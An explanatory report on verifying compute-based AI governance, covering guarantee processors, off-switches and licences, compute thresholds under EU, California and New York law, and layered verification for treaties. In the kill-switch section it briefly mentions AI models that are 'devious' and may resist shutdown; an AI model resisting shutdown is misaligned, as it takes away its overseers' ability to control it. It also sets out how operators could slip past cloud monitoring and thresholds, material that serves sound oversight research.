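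Petrie's main goal is to stop a secret billion-dollar private project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a government that owns the chips and may have helped make them. Nobody has tested the design against either adversary. Ansari describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

### Guarantee processors

An off-switch controls only whether a chip runs, while flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would also control what it runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which can check them against a set of rules.

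The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records and sign a statement that training a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. They could also block work, for example by requiring a current licence for any job above a compute threshold. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states. To keep the rules current, the processor could require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

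Opening the enclosure would erase its secret keys, so the device could no longer sign believable statements. Opening it could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers visible signs of tampering enough for checking past work. A promise about future work requires the fuses, because a government that no longer cared about being caught could otherwise break the seals and keep using the chips.

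Nobody has established what the complete system would cost. *Technical Options* guesses that a "significant" burden would begin at a 1–2% cost increase in normal circumstances, 5% if regulation required the system, and 20% with high-level support. These figures concern what developers might tolerate. The real cost could be higher, because the enclosure must let heat escape and allow for repairs, and the processor must keep up with the fast links between chips. If the tamper sensor fired wrongly once per 1,000 chip-years, a site with 100,000 chips would also destroy about 100 chips a year.

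Deployment would also be slow. *Technical Options* estimates that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If chipmakers began in December 2026, the transition would finish between about August 2030 and late 2034. The design's target was large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unrealistic for a built-in version.

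Adding a guarantee processor to existing servers would be faster. One approach replaces the network card, which handles data travelling between servers. Another uses a spare expansion slot to read the GPU's memory, but NVIDIA's confidential computing currently blocks outside devices from doing that. *Technical Options* mentions a prototype that measures power from outside the chip. A full flexHEG also has to inspect the work, stop it when necessary and withstand an attack on the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules.

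### The dispute over kill switches

A remote command that disables chips would attract saboteurs, because anyone who stole the means to send it could shut down companies and public services that depended on those chips. NVIDIA, which denies that its GPUs contain kill switches, has argued that such controls would create dangerous vulnerabilities. Customers would also trust a chipmaker less if another country controlled the switch, and if they moved to its competitors, the switch would cover fewer of the world's chips.

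Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political. Whoever controlled it would have leverage over other countries, and many states would refuse to accept that. Ansari rates the technology as needing more research and the politics as speculative.

Some people in the industry want off-switches in hardware. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in September 2025 that safety software wrongly assumes people will be able to "pull the plug". According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Ho's proposals include real-time kill switches in AI clusters. Such a switch could belong to the data centre's owner, who already has the right to turn the machines off. It would then help against a model that resists shutdown and give no foreign government new power, though the owner would still have to protect it from hackers.

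Licences avoid the need for a remote "off" command. Petrie chose them because no such signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. Licensing also leaves hackers with no "off" signal to send. If the connection to the issuer fails, the chips keep working until their allowances run out, and Petrie suggests making licences last for days to allow time to restore contact or deliver new ones by hand. The flexHEG design similarly keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the tamper response remotely.

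This works well against sudden sabotage but does little to answer the sovereignty objection, because a government that can refuse the next licence can still stop another country's data centres, only more slowly. Longer licences would give the other country more time to negotiate or find new chips, but they would delay an emergency stop by just as much. Petrie and colleagues list irrevocably allowed workloads among the possible baseline rules, which could protect some uses from any later decision.

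Sharing the keys would help more. If $n$ parties hold keys and $k$ of them must sign each licence, then any $k$ parties can keep the chips running, and any $n-k+1$ can stop the chips by refusing to sign.

| Signatures required | Parties needed to license chips | Parties needed to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

Sharing keys doesn't work with only two rival countries, because either each can license its own chips whenever it likes or each can shut down the other's. Under a two-of-three rule, neither country could do either of these things alone, but each would have to trust the third party not to side with its rival. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that an institution all the major powers would trust with this authority is extremely difficult to find or create.

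## Writing rules that can be checked

Laws and proposals commonly apply six kinds of rule to AI computing, including orders to stop. Each kind requires someone to measure a quantity or operate a switch, and some of the measurements don't exist yet.

| Rule | What someone has to do | Does it work today? | Trust in the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report training above a threshold | Add up the operations that went into a model | Yes, but nobody outside can check the total | High, because the developer supplies the figures |
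| Keep chips in permitted countries | Identify each chip and limit how far away it can be | Inspections do; timing checks are unproven on a large scale | Low for chips that respond; silent chips need a visit |
| Bar certain users | Find out who the customer is and whom it acts for | Partly, through cloud providers' records | High trust in the cloud provider |
| Allow inference but not large training | Recognise the kind of work on every chip | In small tests with genuine readings | High, unless the verifier controls the meters |
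| Cap total computation | Count operations on all chips, including hidden ones | No | Very high |
| Stop on command | End the work and confirm that it has ended | Yes, if the operator is willing; otherwise only by cutting off a site | High for one job, lower for a whole site |

New York may adopt a rule of the last kind. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul is considering a requirement for emergency switches that isolate or shut down an advanced model acting out of control. The state could check compliance by ordering a drill and timing it, but a drill wouldn't reveal a second copy of the model running elsewhere.

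To bar certain users, a cloud provider has to check each customer's identity, owners and stated purpose, much as a bank does. Ansari considers this straightforward for a single provider, but a customer refused by one provider can try another, or try another country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes combining such checks with a reporting scheme, in which a developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model and the cloud provider would confirm the notification before granting access to large numbers of chips.

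A rule that allows inference but forbids large training is hard to write and to check. Reinforcement learning trains a model using its own outputs, so the rule would have to depend on what the operator does with those outputs, which a power meter can't show. The rule could instead forbid parameter updates, which the classifiers recognise fairly well. The verifier would then have to monitor every chip that might perform them.

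To cap total computation, a regulator could limit the number of chips a company has instead of the number of operations it performs. An H100 working at its 16-bit peak all year would perform about $3.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations, so a company with 3,200 of them could not exceed $10^{26}$ in a year. A limit on chips is much easier to check, because an inspector can count them, but it has to be stricter to give the same guarantee. At 40% utilisation the company would get only $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations from its 3,200 chips, and the regulator would have to halve the number of chips to allow for 8-bit work.

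### The thresholds in force

Two laws already use a count of training operations to decide which developers have extra duties, and a third will from January.

| Law | Threshold | Who has the fullest duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | Developers of models above the threshold | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
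| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The example run on 20,000 H100s would pass the EU threshold after about 15 days and the California and New York threshold after about 146. Because the run lasts only 90 days, it would produce a systemic-risk model under EU law but not a frontier model under either state's law.

The laws also differ in which operations count. Both American definitions include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither mentions synthetic data. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate synthetic data if the data is private. A developer that used $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations for training and $8 \times 10^{25}$ to generate private training data would report $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ in Europe, but might reasonably conclude that it was below the American threshold.

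All three laws rely on the developer's own figures. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. The notice includes an estimate of the computation and the method used, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The definition in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers a developer that has used "or intends to use" enough computing power, and only the developer knows what it intends. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to record their "computing assumptions" in a memorandum on whether the law covers them.

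The European Commission can now evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But testing a finished model shows what it can do, not how many operations went into it. New York's original law required an annual independent audit, but lawmakers removed that requirement in March (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, does include independent audits (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). An auditor could compare a developer's reported total of operations with its records of chip-hours, which would expose arithmetic errors but not a consistent set of false records.

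California's legislators seem to have seen the problem. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. One aim is to find definitions that someone other than the developer can verify. Annual revenue currently probably meets that test better than the number of operations does, because accountants already audit it.

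### Why operations are a weaker guide to capability

Legislators chose training operations because models trained with more of them have generally been more capable. That relationship is weakening, partly because developers can improve a model's answers after training by using more computation for each one. A model might write 100 answers to a question and pick the best. The Commission would count that work towards the threshold if the best answer went into training data, but not if it went to a customer. Ansari notes that such methods can greatly change a model's risks without adding to its training total.

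Operations used for reinforcement learning count toward a model's total, and Cooley points out that they could push a model over the American threshold even if the original training run did not. A model's legal status can therefore change long after its main training run. The total also doesn't show how a developer divided the operations between ordinary training and reinforcement learning, so two models with the same total could have quite different abilities, especially on tasks such as programming, where a program can check each attempt.

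Distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's outputs, creates a larger gap. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos's analysis of a developer that trains a "teacher" above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller "student" below the threshold. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training toward the student's total. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the March amendments removed that too. In California, training the teacher would make the company a frontier developer, but the duty to publish a report on each new release applies only to frontier models, so the company could release the student without one.

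Fine-tuning someone else's model is another way to gain capability with little computation. In the EU, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%, so a company could use over 30 times the typical amount before reaching the threshold.

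As AI advances, a fixed threshold for training computation can also become both too low to single out the leading models and too high to catch a particular danger. Training computation for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold set at the level of the largest models would, after two years, catch models trained with only a sixteenth of the leaders' computation. If more efficient algorithms halved the operations needed for some dangerous ability every year, an ability that first took $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations would take $5 \times 10^{24}$ three years later, half the EU threshold.

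Changing the threshold fixes only one of these problems at a time. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to $10^{26}$ with regular reviews, which would exempt models well behind the leaders but miss more of the efficient ones. Lowering it would catch more small models, but Ansari cites Puri's finding that a threshold low enough to stop attacks using miniaturised models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

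### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds usually argue that they only select models for closer examination. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but its developer already knows roughly how much computation it plans to use. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that this is why the duty to notify the European Commission can arise at the planning stage.

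The EU's law works largely as that defence describes. A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's published plan for complying with the EU and California laws, follows the same order. It uses computation to determine which models it covers, then capability tests to determine which safeguards they need. Models in the highest tier for cyberattacks, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI also keeps an older internal framework that doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

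This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a developer has a strong reason to contest a mistaken classification. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because their developers have no reason to come forward and the Commission must learn of them another way. The Commission can act on alerts from a panel of 60 independent experts, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These will probably work better for models on public sale than for models a company uses only internally.

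### What cloud providers and usage policies can't see

A cloud provider could enforce a threshold by tracking how many chip-hours each customer uses. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to issue automatic warnings when a customer reaches some fraction of the legal limit, without inspecting the customer's data or code. At 40% utilisation, $10^{26}$ operations take about 70 million H100-hours, so a provider might set its warning at 35 million. A customer that split the work equally among four providers would use 17.5 million hours at each and set off no warnings.

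The providers could detect this by pooling their records. Each would have a customer occupying about 8,100 H100s for 90 days, and the four accounts added together would be hard to overlook. Smaller jobs are harder to connect. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that BLOOM, an openly available language model, could in theory have been trained in 58 separate jobs of $10^{22}$ operations each. Pooling works only if the providers know who really owns each account, and privacy law may restrict what they can share, particularly between Europe and the United States.

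INTELLECT-1 was too small to show whether anyone could train a leading model over ordinary internet connections. If the method works at a much larger scale, a rule that relies on each provider watching its own customers will fail for the runs that matter most.

Usage policies have an even narrower reach. A provider has no record of what customers do on their own hardware. A developer also can't enforce a policy on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, once people run it on their own chips. Licences built into the chips could cover this hardware, but existing chips don't have them.

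Even on hardware it manages, a provider may not be entitled to inspect a customer's work closely. It can read chip-hours and power draw without learning much about the customer's business. To establish which model a customer trained, and on what data, it would have to inspect code and data that the customer wants to keep secret. Heim and colleagues, cited by Ansari, judge that such detailed checks aren't currently possible without that access. Governments have similar worries about treaties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or capacity of a country's chips could reveal strategic information. A rule therefore has to specify which readings a verifier may take as well as what the operator may do.

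### Six layers of verification

Because every method has gaps, Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere propose using several together. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they divide the verifier's task into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as the operator described it?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other work?
- Are there any undeclared data centres?

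The scheme has six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could answer all four questions without help from the other layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | The verifier has to trust the chips, and may have to replace insecure ones |
| Network taps | Outside devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
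| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total work, and reruns check the declared part | Needs a trusted cluster and new sensors |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Other countries may be unable to check it |

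The benefit of combining layers is easy to calculate if they fail independently. Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that layer $j$ detects a violation of the kind covered by question $i$. The chance that at least one layer detects it is

$$D_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - p_{ij})$$

An operator who knows these chances will choose the violation that is hardest to detect, so the strength of the whole system is the smallest $D_i$. For example, two layers that each have a 60% chance of detecting a violation have an 84% chance together. But if only one of them looks for undeclared data centres, an operator who builds one faces a 60% chance of detection. Adding a third layer inside the declared data centres would raise the chance there to about 94% but leave the overall figure at 60%.

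The layers probably aren't fully independent. Whistleblowing and interviews could both fail if a government staffed a secret site with a small, loyal group. Small violations could also add up, for instance if an operator combined some unrecorded work at a declared site with a modest hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each question below the overall limit.

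They expect operators to be able to get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress, but the three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Some pieces already exist. The EU has its whistleblower channel, and SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, though New York removed similar protections from its own law. In a pilot, the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used confidential computing to run safety tests privately.

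The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. The number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling, so the scheme can't keep that ability out of reach indefinitely. Baker and colleagues see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. They also recommend responding to unclear evidence in stages, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation to a temporary pause. A staged response matters for any rule that relies on classifiers, because most of their alarms may be false.

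### The mechanisms that treaties need

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how soon someone could use them, and considered which suit domestic law and which suit treaties. Those that suit domestic law are mostly ready or need only ordinary engineering. They include cloud providers' records, identity checks on customers, account suspensions and reports of training above a threshold. A domestic regulator can rely on them because it has legal power over the companies that keep the records.

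A treaty between rivals can't rely on that kind of cooperation. Ansari rates several of the mechanisms it needs most as still requiring research and development: protected counters of operations, proofs of training, guarantee processors and off-switches in the chips. Ansari gives the lowest rating, speculative, to requiring several governments to approve each large training run with cryptographic signatures. The main exception is physical inspection, which suits a treaty well and is available now, but takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

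Ansari estimates that the critical mechanisms will take six to eight years or more in total, based on the estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment. Those figures add up to 5.5 to 8 years, so work that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The timing matters because governments can require new features in every advanced chip only while a few companies make those chips. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that leverage has eroded by about 2032, and in the optimistic one it lasts until about 2036.

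These dates are rough. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. Experts disagree about whether hardware checks between rival states are even possible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

Ansari argues that governments should pay for the missing research instead of passing laws that assume it has succeeded, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. Meanwhile, governments could agree on common standards for chip registers and customer checks. A treaty signed in the next few years would have to rely mainly on registers, inspections, sealed meters and people willing to report violations.
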